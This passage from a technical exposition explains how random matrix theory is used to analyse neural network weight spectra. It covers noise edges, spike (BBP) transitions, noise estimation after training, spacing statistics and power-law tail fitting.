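A convolutional layer stores its weights in a four-dimensional array, which must be flattened into a matrix before its singular values can be computed. Thamm and colleagues use the longest dimension for the rows and combine the other three into the columns. One of their networks has a layer with 300 input channels, 150 output channels and 5-by-5 filters, which becomes a 300-by-3,750 matrix. Flattening by output channel would instead give a 150-by-7,500 matrix. For pure noise with unit variance, the squared singular values divided by the longer side would range from 0.51 to 1.65 in the first matrix and from 0.74 to 1.30 in the second, so a threshold from one layout is wrong for the other. Thamm and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is somewhat arbitrary, but they found the same qualitative results with similar ones.

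Attention layers, which pass information between words in a language model, raise a similar issue. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and the software usually joins their matrices into one. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) analysed each head separately in language models of the OLMo 2 family. The smallest of these has 16 heads and a width of 2,048, so each head's block is 2,048 by 128. Noise would produce eigenvalues up to 4 in the joined matrix, but only up to 1.56 in a single block. An eigenvalue of 2 would therefore be an obvious outlier in one head's spectrum but be hidden in the bulk of the joined matrix. When Borodin and colleagues trained a finished model further on a specialised domain such as mathematics, some heads changed substantially whatever the domain, while others changed only for particular ones.

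Checkpoints should be closest together at the start. Martin and Mahoney saved a small image classifier after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and found that its spectra left their random shape within the first few. Later changes were hard to see, although one layer's largest eigenvalue kept rising, from about 3 to about 4. Saving at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on reaches step 65,536 with 18 checkpoints. But when Prakash and Martin trained a digit classifier for up to ten million steps, the outliers they were looking for appeared only after its test accuracy had peaked. Evenly spaced checkpoints are therefore worth adding to the doubling ones.

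One should also save the singular vectors, or the full weights from which to recompute them. In the domain-training experiments of Borodin and colleagues, the singular values hardly moved and most of the change was in the vectors, so a log of singular values alone would have shown little change. When they put the old singular values back into the model after its mathematics training, its accuracy on school-level maths problems stayed the same. Storing the top 20 pairs of vectors for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 1% of the space of the full matrix.

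### Norms and ranks as summary statistics

With hundreds of matrices and dozens of checkpoints, nobody looks at every histogram. Three statistics condense a spectrum into one number each:

- the spectral norm is the largest singular value, s₁;
- the stable rank, as before, is (s₁² + s₂² + …)/s₁²;
- the effective rank is exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ/(s₁ + s₂ + …).

The negated sum in the last formula is the entropy of the normalised singular values. Some authors report the entropy itself or use squared singular values, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. The two-by-two matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a spectral norm of 3, a stable rank of 1.11 and an effective rank of 1.75.

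These numbers need a random baseline, as the histogram does. A 1,500-by-1,000 matrix of pure noise has rank 1,000 but a stable rank of only about 303, because its largest singular value is well above the typical one. If a spike doubles the largest eigenvalue, the stable rank falls by half, but the effective rank changes by less than 0.1%, since the spike is one singular value among a thousand. The stable rank is therefore better for detecting a single strong direction, while the effective rank responds when spectral weight shifts across many directions.

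Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant changes the spectral norm but neither rank. In the smallest model that Borodin and colleagues trained, the spectral norm peaked at around 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text and then declined. Martin and Mahoney use another ratio, the MP soft rank, λ₊/λ_max, which is the edge of the fitted bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is 1 for noise and falls as a spike moves out from the bulk, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of the edge.

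### Judging an eigenvalue near the edge

The Marchenko–Pastur edge is exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite one, the largest noise eigenvalue varies from draw to draw, and Martin and Mahoney give the scale of this variation. For an h-by-d matrix with h ≥ d and unit variance, it is

δ = √(d/h) · λ₊^(2/3) · d^(−2/3).

For the 1,500-by-1,000 layer, λ₊ is 3.30 and δ is 0.018. The largest noise eigenvalue is approximately λ₊ + δX, where X is a random number from the Tracy–Widom distribution, which *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) gives as the limit for weight matrices at initialisation. This distribution has a mean of about −1.2, a standard deviation of about 1.3 and a longer tail on the right. The largest noise eigenvalue is therefore 3.28 on average and exceeds 3.34 in about one draw in a hundred.

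An eigenvalue at 3.4 lies 5.6 δ above the edge. Noise would produce a value that large in roughly five matrices per million, so the eigenvalue looks like a spike even though it is only 3% beyond the edge. The number of tests also matters. Someone who checks 100 layers at 50 checkpoints makes 5,000 tests, and a cut-off of one in a hundred would flag about 50 of them by chance. A cut-off of five in a million would produce about 0.03 false alarms on average.

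The test assumes that the noise has variance one. If the variance were 1.03, the edge would be at 3.40 and the eigenvalue would be unremarkable, so the variance estimate has to be accurate to about one percent here. That is easy at initialisation, because 1.5 million weights are enough to estimate the variance to about 0.1%, but it is the hardest part of the test after training.

### Estimating the noise after training

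The simplest baseline is the saved initialisation, with its spectrum computed in the same way. This automatically accounts for initialisation conventions, which often cause errors. For example, the common Glorot initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2/(h + d), where h is the layer's longer side and d the shorter. For the 1,500-by-1,000 layer, the noise edge of WᵀW is then 3.96 instead of 3.30. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) recommends a variance of 1/h because the edges then depend only on the matrix's shape and never exceed 4. Some networks start from orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal, so the Marchenko–Pastur law doesn't describe them even at initialisation.

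The initial spectrum becomes a poor baseline once weight decay has changed the scale of the bulk. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. Borodin and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, so each step at the peak rate shrinks the weights by 4 × 10⁻⁵ of their size. After 10,000 such steps, the initial noise has shrunk to 0.67 times its original size and 0.45 times its original variance, and the edge for our layer has fallen from 3.30 to 1.48. An eigenvalue of 2 would then be a clear spike, although it lies well inside the initial bulk. Noise from small batches has the opposite effect because it adds variance.

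One can estimate the current scale by randomly permuting the entries of the trained matrix, which keeps every weight but destroys their arrangement, and recomputing the spectrum. Martin and Mahoney recommend at least 100 shuffles. If an eigenvalue exceeds the largest eigenvalue of all 100 shuffled copies, a random arrangement of the same weights would exceed them all at most about once in 101 tries. A truncated SVD is enough for this comparison, which needs only the top of each spectrum.

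A shuffled matrix overestimates the noise, however, because it contains the weight of the spikes too, now spread over all directions. Suppose the layer has ten spikes with eigenvalues of 30. They raise the average eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the entries, from 1 to about 1.3. The shuffled edge is then near 4.3, and a genuine spike at 3.4 would go unnoticed. Borodin and colleagues therefore follow Martin and Mahoney in correcting the estimate:

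1. Shuffle the matrix and compute its variance.
2. Find the edge that this variance implies.
3. Add up the original eigenvalues beyond the edge, divide by the number of eigenvalues and subtract the result from the variance.
4. Compute the edge again from the corrected variance.

In the example this brings the variance back to about 1. The estimate ends up one or two percent low because each of the ten eigenvalues also contains some noise. That error is larger than the Tracy–Widom fluctuation.

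A nonzero mean weight can also produce an outlier. If the entries of the 1,500-by-1,000 matrix have a mean of 0.06, the mean alone contributes a singular value of about 73, which is above the largest one from the noise, and shuffling does not remove it. Prakash and Martin subtracted each layer's mean to rule this out. Some of their matrices still had outliers, which they interpret as a possible sign of overfitting.

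A quantile–quantile (Q–Q) plot shows whether the bulk has the right shape. It plots the sorted eigenvalues against the values that the Marchenko–Pastur law with unit variance predicts for the same ranks. Noise of variance σ² gives a straight line through the origin with slope σ², so weight decay changes the slope but leaves the line straight. Spikes sit abruptly off the line at the right-hand end, while a heavy tail bends away from it gradually. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) describes two ways to estimate the noise scale. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis in effect fits this line to the middle of the spectrum, where spikes have little influence. Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a narrow bell curve and fits the Marchenko–Pastur density to the sum of the curves.

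Standard p-values from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test are unreliable for testing the fit because they assume independent samples, and eigenvalues are not independent. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Eigenvalues spread out more evenly than independent numbers, so this gap comes out too small. Prakash and Martin obtained nominal p-values of about 1.0 for matrices that fit well, and they calibrated the test by simulating whole random matrices.

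All of these estimates treat W as noise plus a low-rank signal. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) makes the same split as a modelling device, without claiming that trained vision transformers (image models built from attention layers) consist of noise and a few strong directions. When the split between noise and signal is unclear, the edge of the bulk is unclear too. For example, Martin and Mahoney fitted one layer of their small classifier in two ways. They counted 9 spikes when they matched the visible end of the bulk and 18 when they matched the density just below it.

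A cruder check is to look for eigenvalues at zero, the lower end of the spectrum. *SETOL* (2025) notes that a random rectangular matrix should have none when the eigenvalues are computed on its shorter side, and that well-trained layers generally have none either. Martin and Mahoney found that the smallest singular value was close to zero in 6 of 24 fully connected layers from published image classifiers.

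### Kernels have spikes before training

A kernel normally has outlier eigenvalues at step zero. In a wide layer of ReLU neurons whose inputs are Gaussian with unit variance, each neuron has an average output of about 0.40, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Even two unrelated inputs therefore have a CK entry of about 0.16. On 2,000 probe inputs, this constant adds an eigenvalue of about 320, while the average eigenvalue is 0.5. Real data add more outliers because photographs differ in overall brightness and fall into groups of similar images, and a random layer largely preserves these similarities. The NTK also includes them directly through its factor x·x′.

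The networks that Wang and colleagues studied avoided most of this, because tanh outputs average to zero and their inputs had no preferred direction. In other setups, the baseline should be the kernel of the untrained network on the same probe set, preferably for several random initialisations. Only spikes that appear, grow or rotate relative to that baseline are evidence of learning.

### Is the bulk still random after training?

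The histogram is a coarse test of randomness, so Thamm and colleagues also looked at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix these values repel each other, so very small gaps are rare. A symmetric two-by-two matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b shows why. Its eigenvalues differ by √((a − c)² + 4b²), which is close to zero only if a is close to c and b is close to zero.

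To compare gaps from crowded and sparse parts of the spectrum, Thamm and colleagues first stretched the scale so that the average gap was one everywhere. For large random matrices, the gaps s then follow, to a very good approximation, the Wigner surmise:

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

If the singular values were independent, the density of the gaps would be exp(−s) instead. The two predictions differ most for small gaps. Gaps shorter than a tenth of the average would make up 9.5% of the total under independence, but only 0.8% under the Wigner surmise. The Wigner surmise has no adjustable parameters, and it holds for a wide class of random matrices whatever the distribution of their entries.

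Thamm and colleagues tested 22 layers from trained image classifiers, which ranged from their own small networks to AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. They could not reject the Wigner surmise at the 5% level in any layer, and the smallest p-value was 0.16. They also fitted a family of curves whose parameter is 0 for independent values and 1 for the Wigner surmise, and obtained values between 0.79 and 1.04. In a second test, they counted the singular values in longer stretches of the spectrum. In a stretch that should hold ten, the count would have a variance of 10 if the values were independent and about 0.9 in a random matrix. The trained networks stayed close to the random-matrix curve. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) also reports local random-matrix statistics in real networks.

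Thamm and colleagues conclude that most of the spectrum remains random after training and that the learned information sits in the largest singular values and their vectors. The spacing test supports using a random baseline to locate the edge of the bulk, but the claim about where the learned information sits is harder to establish. Thamm and colleagues themselves describe a student network that perfectly copies a teacher with random weights. Everything the student learned would be in its weights, yet its spectrum would pass every test for randomness. The spacing test also doesn't distinguish between ways of learning. It gave the same result for lazy, ordinary and strongly feature-learning versions of their classifier, even though their histograms and singular vectors differed.

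A departure from random statistics is not a reliable sign of success. *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)* (2025) compares two networks trained to solve physical equations. The one that solved its equation had weights closer to random-matrix predictions than the one that failed.

Experiments that alter the bulk give a more direct answer, which depends on what is altered. Borodin and colleagues shuffled a language model's singular values among their directions. Shuffling all of them reduced the model's quality almost to zero, but shuffling only those in the bulk did no significant damage. The exact size of a bulk singular value therefore matters little, but the experiment does not show that the bulk directions could be deleted, because it left them in place. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that even small singular values can be important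 in transformers, the family of networks that includes current language models, and that their importance depends on whether the model is fine-tuned before they are removed.

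## Reading spikes

An eigenvalue beyond the noise edge, called a spike, is evidence of structure. Random matrix theory gives estimates, based on the spike's distance from the edge, of how strong the direction added by training is and how closely the spike's singular vectors follow it. The theory also gives a minimum strength below which an added direction produces no spike.

### One planted direction in noise

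Take a square matrix Z with m rows and m columns, whose entries are independent random numbers with variance 1/m. For large m its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. Now choose two vectors u and v of length one without looking at Z, and plant a direction in it:

W = Z + θuvᵀ.

Here θ is the strength of the planted direction, not the parameter vector of the lazy-training formulas. The largest singular value of W rises above the noise edge once θ exceeds 1, even though the edge is at 2. Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché analysed this kind of threshold for covariance matrices in 2005, and researchers now call it the BBP transition.

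The derivation is easiest with a symmetric matrix. Let S be the 2m × 2m matrix with Z in its upper right corner, Zᵀ in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are the singular values of Z, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they fill the range from −2 to 2. If we add θuvᵀ to Z, S gains the term θppᵀ, where p is u stacked on v and divided by √2. S also gains a mirror-image term, which matters only for the negative eigenvalues.

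1. Suppose W has a singular value s above 2. Then s is also an eigenvalue of S + θppᵀ, with an eigenvector y of length one: Sy + θ(p·y)p = sy.
2. Solving for y gives y = θ(p·y)(s − S)⁻¹p. The inverse exists because s lies outside the noise range.
3. Taking the inner product with p and cancelling p·y leaves 1 = θ pᵀ(s − S)⁻¹p.
4. Since p has no relation to S, it spreads evenly over the eigenvectors of S, and pᵀ(s − S)⁻¹p is the average of 1/(s − μ) over the noise eigenvalues μ. Call this average g(s). For this noise, g(s) = (s − √(s² − 4))/2.

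A spike therefore sits wherever g(s) = 1/θ. At the edge, g equals 1, and it falls towards zero as s grows, so the equation has a solution only if θ is above 1. The formula for g also implies s = g + 1/g, so the spike's position is

s = θ + 1/θ.

Requiring y in step 2 to have length one then gives the squared overlap (the squared cosine) between the spike's singular vectors and the planted ones:

(v₁·v)² = (u₁·u)² = 1 − 1/θ².

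| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00, the noise edge | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The threshold is 1 because Z stretches any direction chosen in advance by a factor of about 1, and θ has to exceed that. The extra 1/θ in the spike's position comes from the noise, which pushes the spike outwards and also tilts its singular vectors away from u and v.

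By the same formulas, a spike at s implies a strength of θ = (s + √(s² − 4))/2. In the square layer from Martin and Mahoney's small CIFAR-10 network, the noise variance was about 0.8 and the largest eigenvalue about 7.2. On the scale used here, that is a singular value of √(7.2/0.8) = 3, so the strength is about 2.6 and the squared overlap about 0.85. These estimates hold only if the rest of the matrix still behaves like the original noise.

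Just above the threshold, the position of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW is a poor way to detect a spike. A strength of 1.1 puts that eigenvalue at 4.036, against an edge of 4. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, noise alone produces an eigenvalue above 4.036 in about one draw in forty. The singular vector is more informative here, since its predicted cosine with the planted direction is about 0.42, versus about 0.03 for a random vector.

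A planted signal below the threshold produces no spike in the spectrum, but the network can still use it. Suppose θ = 0.9 and the layer receives inputs x with independent standard Gaussian entries. Along the output direction u, the planted term contributes a variance of 0.81 and the noise contributes about 1. The planted feature v·x therefore accounts for about 45% of the variance in what a later layer reads from this direction, although no histogram of W would show anything unusual. This fits what Thamm and colleagues found in their lazy classifier, where the spectrum of a layer barely moved but resetting its weights reduced accuracy. A missing spike is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing.

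Most layers are not square. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, give the position for an aspect ratio A of at least 1. If the noise entries have variance one over the number of rows, the spike in WᵀW lies at

(θ² + 1)(θ² + 1/A)/θ², provided that θ² is above 1/√A.

For the 1,500-by-1,000 layer with unit-variance weights, an update needs a singular value of at least about 35 to create a spike, which is half the largest singular value of the noise.

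Whether the overlap grows smoothly from zero depends on the shape of the bulk. For a symmetric matrix, the condition g(s) = 1/θ also holds for other kinds of noise, with g computed from that noise. According to *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026), if the slope of g stays finite at the edge, the overlap jumps to a positive value at the threshold. This happens when the density of eigenvalues thins out gradually instead of ending sharply. In a trained layer whose bulk has lost its sharp edge, a spike that has only just separated may already be well aligned, and the conversions in the table no longer apply.

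### What one gradient step plants

In a network, the data determine the planted input direction, which for the first gradient step on W is the vector Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ. Ba and colleagues, who proved this, multiply the learning rate η by √h to cancel a factor in their network's formula, and the initial entries of W have variance 1/d. In these units the step has the strength

θ = ηc‖(1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ‖,

where c is the average slope of the nonlinear function σ on standard Gaussian inputs, about 0.61 for tanh. If W is square, a spike appears when this number passes 1.

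Suppose the teacher is linear and noiseless, y = β·x, and there are twice as many examples as input dimensions. The vector in the formula then has a length of about √1.5, so a tanh network gets a spike at learning rates above about 1.35. The vector is not exactly parallel to β, because with so few examples a third of its squared length comes from chance correlations in the sample. At η = 2 the strength is about 1.5. The spike's squared overlap with β is then 0.55 (for the noise in W) times 0.67 (for the limited data), or about 0.36. This is a cosine of 0.6, even though a linear function can represent this teacher exactly.

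The same formula shows how a spike can arise with no connection to the teacher. If the teacher is (z² − 1)/√2 with z = β·x, inputs and labels have no linear correlation, so the vector Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ comes only from chance correlations in the particular sample. The vector is still nonzero. With the same amount of data, a step at η = 3 adds a direction of strength about 1.3, which produces a spike in the spectrum.

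Ba and colleagues also worked out when the step improves predictions. After the step on W, they fitted the output weights on fresh examples by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). They compared the result with the best that fixed kernels can do, including the conjugate kernel and neural tangent kernel at initialization and any kernel that depends only on distances or inner products between inputs. When the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension, these kernels learn only the linear part of the teacher, so their error can't fall below the variance of the nonlinear part.

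- If η stays constant as the network grows, the step improves on the initial conjugate kernel, but the network still can't beat the best linear function of the inputs. A fixed number of such steps doesn't change this.
- If η grows in proportion to √h, the network can get below the kernels' limit for some teachers.

This happens because η determines how far each neuron moves. With a constant η, each neuron's weight vector changes by about 1/√h of its length. The neuron's output then changes almost linearly, so all the neurons together add only a linear function of the new direction. When η grows like √h, each weight vector changes by an amount comparable to its length, and σ makes the neuron's output depend nonlinearly on the new direction.

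A spike needs only a constant learning rate η above the threshold, so a wide range of learning rates produces an aligned spike in a network that would do no better than a linear model even if its output weights were refit. The proofs assume Gaussian inputs, a smooth σ with mean zero and a teacher with one hidden direction, but the gap between the learning rates needed to produce a visible spike and those needed to beat a kernel is large enough that it is unlikely to vanish outside those assumptions.

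### Many steps, and directions that depend on the initial weights

The BBP formulas require the planted direction to be unrelated to the noise. This is nearly true for the first training step but not for later ones, because the activations and error signals that make up the later updates have passed through the initial weights.

The effect can be large in the extreme case where u is the direction to which Z already sends v, rather than being chosen independently. The planted term then amplifies Z's existing action on v, so W = Z(I + θvvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. The threshold falls from 1 to √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. The direction of strength 0.9, invisible in the table, now produces a singular value of 2.23, from which the standard formula would estimate a strength of 1.6.

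In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Clarissa Lauditi, Cengiz Pehlevan and Blake Bordelon developed a two-stage theory for such dependent directions. They first calculate how the activations and error signals evolve during training in a very wide network, including how each responds to the initial weights. They then send a hypothetical probe vector through the trained matrix and look for the isolated eigenvalues, which are the values at which the response diverges. In practice, they build a matrix from the first-stage quantities and find where its determinant is zero. The **BBP time** is the smallest number of training steps after which an isolated eigenvalue exists outside the bulk.

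In simulations of a tanh network with three hidden layers and a teacher with one hidden direction, the largest eigenvalue grew as predicted. The theory also covers linear networks whose width, input dimension and number of examples are comparable.

Lauditi and colleagues divide the network's output by a number γ. A small γ makes training lazy, while a large γ forces the hidden weights to move further to fit the labels. In their linear networks, a larger γ left the outliers further from the bulk after the same number of steps. Under the maximal-update scaling, the BBP time and the later growth of the outliers barely changed with width in these networks. Under the scaling of Jacot's theorem, both changed strongly with width, and the widest networks approached the lazy limit. Spectra from networks of different widths are therefore comparable only if the scaling was designed to make them so.

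To check whether a few outliers also separate from a fixed bulk in a realistic network, Lauditi and colleagues trained residual convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps, at widths up to 2,048. In the layer they plotted, a few spikes left the bulk, which otherwise stayed in place, and the width-256 network behaved much like the width-2,048 one. They did not predict the spikes' positions. The determinant involves a matrix whose size is four times the number of planted directions, and 1,000 steps with 128 images each could plant 128,000 of them. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern but does not test the formula.

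Spikes in the weights also affect the largest stable learning rate. On the squared loss, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue in suitable units. If ηλ exceeds 2, this factor is below −1 and the error grows, so the largest stable learning rate is 2/λ_max. For a two-layer linear network with plenty of data, the NTK's eigenvalues are exactly those of WᵀW/h plus a constant q, the mean squared output weight.

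For a square W and q = 1, λ_max is 4 + 1 = 5 before training. A planted direction of strength 3 raises it to about 12.1, so the largest stable learning rate falls to 41% of its initial value. In simulations of linear networks, the top NTK eigenvalue predicted the largest stable learning rate, which hardly depended on width under the maximal-update scaling. This would explain why engineers can tune a learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Lauditi and colleagues demonstrated the link between the eigenvalue and the learning rate only for linear networks.

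### Step size and initial noise

Chanju Park and colleagues, in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, studied a simpler model, in which one can write the time of the transition in a single line. The student is a linear map W that learns a teacher uvᵀ of strength 1 from unlimited data. Each step moves W a fraction ε of the way to the teacher, so after t steps

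W = kW₀ + (1 − k)uvᵀ, with k = (1 − ε)ᵗ.

The planted direction grows while the initial noise shrinks. In the super-wide networks that Lauditi and colleagues studied, by contrast, the bulk stays fixed and only the spike moves. For a square matrix whose initial entries have variance σ²/m, a spike appears once (1 − k)/k exceeds σ. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that happens at the seventh step. By then the loss has already fallen to less than a quarter of its starting value, mostly because the noise has shrunk. With σ = 3, the spike takes 14 steps and the loss has fallen by about 95%. The general formula for the critical time is

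t = −ln(1 + r^(1/4)σ)/ln(1 − ε),

for a matrix with aspect ratio r and step sizes between 0 and 1. A spike can therefore date the moment when a direction becomes visible, but the learning of that direction began earlier.

Park and colleagues mapped the outcomes against the step size and the initial variance and called the result a trainability phase diagram. They named its regions after the phases of a magnet. For a square matrix with σ = 3, the formulas give these boundaries:

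| Step size ε | Spectrum after one step | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.75 | no spike (disordered) | a spike appears later, as the noise shrinks |
| 0.75 to 1 | aligned spike (ferromagnetic) | steady convergence |
| 1 to 1.5 | aligned spike (paramagnetic) | overshoots the teacher and oscillates |
| 1.5 to 2 | no spike (second disordered phase) | oscillates with a slowly shrinking error |
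| above 2 | no spike | diverges |

As σ grows, the range that gives an immediate spike and steady convergence narrows towards nothing.

In the large-step region, spikes can appear and disappear during training. At ε = 1.9 and σ = 3, the formula gives a spike after step 7, none after step 8 and a spike again after step 9, because W swings from one side of the teacher to the other. A single checkpoint could therefore show either state. In simulations of tanh networks, the alignment that large steps produced at the start weakened over 75 iterations. Limited data can also make a spike disappear. With as many examples as input dimensions, the spike existed only for a narrow range of step sizes and merged back into the bulk at larger ones.

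The step-size boundaries differ between networks. For a square matrix with σ = 1, the linear model develops an aligned spike immediately and converges steadily at step sizes between 0.5 and 1. With a ReLU after the matrix, the range is roughly 1.33 to 2. In deeper networks, Park and colleagues could calculate boundaries only for the first layer and the first step. The diagram is most useful as a warning that a spectrum with no spike can come from steps that are too small, steps that are too large, or a run that needs more time.

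### When there are too many directions to count

So far each spike has stood for one planted direction. Forner and colleagues asked what happens when the number of planted directions is a fixed fraction f of the matrix's columns. If all of them have the same strength, their eigenvalues spread out and form a bulk of their own. A gap between this signal bulk and the noise bulk opens only at a higher strength than a single direction needs. For a square matrix and small f the threshold is approximately

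θ² = 1 + 2.4f^(1/3).

The cube root makes the threshold rise steeply at first. At f = 0.001, the required θ has already risen from 1 to about 1.11. For ten directions in a matrix with 1,000 columns, it is about 1.23. Below the threshold, noise and signal merge into one bulk that extends beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge. Such a spectrum clearly isn't pure noise, but nobody can count the directions in it.

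This matters for large models because the number of directions grows with the number of outputs. Each output class produces its own error signal, which adds its own outer products to the weights. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, ImageNet has 1,000, and a language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary.

Lauditi and colleagues found that the picture of a fixed bulk with a few outliers broke down in both of the larger settings:

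- In an image classifier of width 256 trained on ImageNet, the test loss dropped after about 100,000 images. Meanwhile the bulk of a hidden layer shifted to the left and a tail grew beyond the noise edge.
- They trained six-layer language models on 4 billion tokens of web text, at widths from 192 to 1,536. Training changed the whole distribution of singular values. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, far more than the width of any of the models.

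For these models, the number of eigenvalues beyond the original edge no longer measures the number of learned directions, because the noise edge has moved and the signal fills much of the spectrum.

Lauditi and colleagues propose the number of outputs as the cause and support it with a linear network whose output and input dimensions are comparable. After one gradient step its bulk is no longer a Marchenko–Pastur bulk. When the network is very wide, the initial eigenvalues all sit at 1, and the step moves the upper edge to

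1 + γ²(1 + √(D/C))²,

where D is the input dimension and C the number of outputs. With γ = 1 and C = D, the edge goes from 1 to 5, and a continuous range of eigenvalues fills the space in between.

The explanation is plausible, but the networks also differed in how they were trained. The CIFAR-10 networks used plain stochastic gradient descent, while the ImageNet and language models used Adam, and the language models also had a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay shrinks the bulk, and Wang and colleagues got heavy-tailed spectra from Adam on a task with a single output. Training the same architecture with the same optimiser, once on 10 classes and once on 1,000, would separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the optimiser.

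### What a spike is evidence of

A spike that passes the noise tests shows that the matrix amplifies one direction more than noise would. In the simple case of a few independent directions, its position also gives the strength of that direction. The spike doesn't show what the direction encodes. It may be chance correlations in the sample or, as in Demir and Doğan's simulations, something unrelated to the target. A spike doesn't indicate low test error either. The full-batch networks of Wang and colleagues had a well-aligned spike and still predicted worse than the lazy benchmark.

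Park and colleagues, for example, trained networks with one hidden layer to predict a person's age from face photographs in the UTKFace dataset, varying the step size and the initial variance. When the steps were somewhat too large, training still converged, but to a poor solution. The leading singular vectors of the first layer then closely matched the principal components of the photographs, which are the directions along which the pictures vary most and are computed without the age labels.

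When steps are too large, the error signal at the hidden layer fluctuates with no stable relation to the label. Over many steps, the updates therefore accumulate along the directions in which the images vary most.

Since a real dataset has no known teacher, Park and colleagues compared the leading directions of networks trained from different random starts. Agreement between runs rules out an accident of the initial weights, but it isn't enough to identify a learned feature, because networks trained with overly large steps also agreed on their leading direction, though not on the directions after it. The networks with low test error agreed on many directions, and their leading directions differed from the principal components of the photographs.

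## Measuring a heavy tail

When a spectrum trails off gradually with no clear edge, there are no separate spikes to count. Researchers instead assume that the density of eigenvalues λ above some cutoff falls in proportion to λ^(−α), and they estimate the tail exponent α from the eigenvalues above that cutoff. Software will return an α for any matrix, including one that contains only noise, so the estimate needs to be accompanied by evidence that the tail follows a power law.

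### The Hill estimator

If k eigenvalues lie above a cutoff c and follow a power law exactly, the logarithms ln(λ/c) follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/(α − 1). Averaging the logarithms and solving for α gives the Hill estimator:

α = 1 + k / Σᵢ ln(λᵢ/c).

Suppose the five largest eigenvalues of a layer are 20, 12, 9, 7 and 5. With a cutoff of 5, the four logarithms are 1.39, 0.88, 0.59 and 0.34. They add up to 3.19, so α = 1 + 4/3.19 ≈ 2.26. A higher cutoff changes the answer:

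| Cutoff | Eigenvalues above it | α | Standard error | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.26 | 0.63 | 0.345 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.63 | 0.94 | 0.336 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.84 | 1.30 | 0.411 |

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard error as (α − 1)/√k for independent data. The three estimates are well within one standard error of each other, so they are not evidence that α changed. Eigenvalues are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows that an estimate from only a few of them is imprecise.

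Fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes is another common method, but it is much less accurate. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with α = 2.5. The line fits gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on the width of the bins, while the Hill estimator gave 2.50.

### Choosing the cutoff

Some researchers keep a fixed share of the eigenvalues, such as the top half. Clauset and colleagues instead choose the cutoff from the data. For each candidate cutoff, they fit α to the data above it, compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D between those data and the fitted power law, and keep the cutoff with the smallest D. In the example this cutoff is 7, but its D is only negligibly smaller than the next smallest.

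A cutoff that is too low biases α by including eigenvalues that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high only discards usable data. In simulations with a deliberately difficult test distribution, the method estimated the cutoff well when the tail held about 1,000 or more values. Once the cutoff is known, about 50 values are enough for a reasonable estimate of α. Few weight matrices have 1,000 eigenvalues in the tail, since many have fewer than 1,000 in total.

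The distance D also responds weakly to the far end of the tail, according to the documentation of the widely used software package *Powerlaw* (2013). The main alternative, the Anderson–Darling distance, gives the far end more weight, but using it can discard too much data for a good fit. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) report in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* that the method of Clauset and colleagues can reject a power law even for data simulated from one.

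The two ways of choosing a cutoff give very different values of α on pure noise. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, generated 10,000 untrained 512-by-512 layers and estimated α with a tool that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov cutoff. The values ran from 3.5 to 57, with a median of 9.0. Keeping the top half of the eigenvalues instead would give an α of about 2.1 for a large square matrix of noise, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. Values of α from the two methods therefore can't be compared.

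Large values of α are especially suspect. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, consider the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method very good for α between 2 and 4 but imprecise above 4, and they note that a large α may mean the power law is a poor model. *SETOL* also warns that a large α is hard to estimate reliably.

### Is it a power law at all?

A power law has no upper end, but a trained matrix has a largest eigenvalue. One way to allow for this is the exponentially truncated power law, whose density is proportional to

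λ^(−α) e^(−βλ), with β small and positive.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that this form can describe weight spectra more informatively. On logarithmic axes its slope is −(α + βλ), so the curve gets steeper as λ grows. With α = 2 and β = 0.05, it falls like a power law with exponent 2.25 near λ = 5 and with exponent 3 near λ = 20. A plain power law fitted to the same data would give an α above 2, so the α a study reports depends on which form it fitted.

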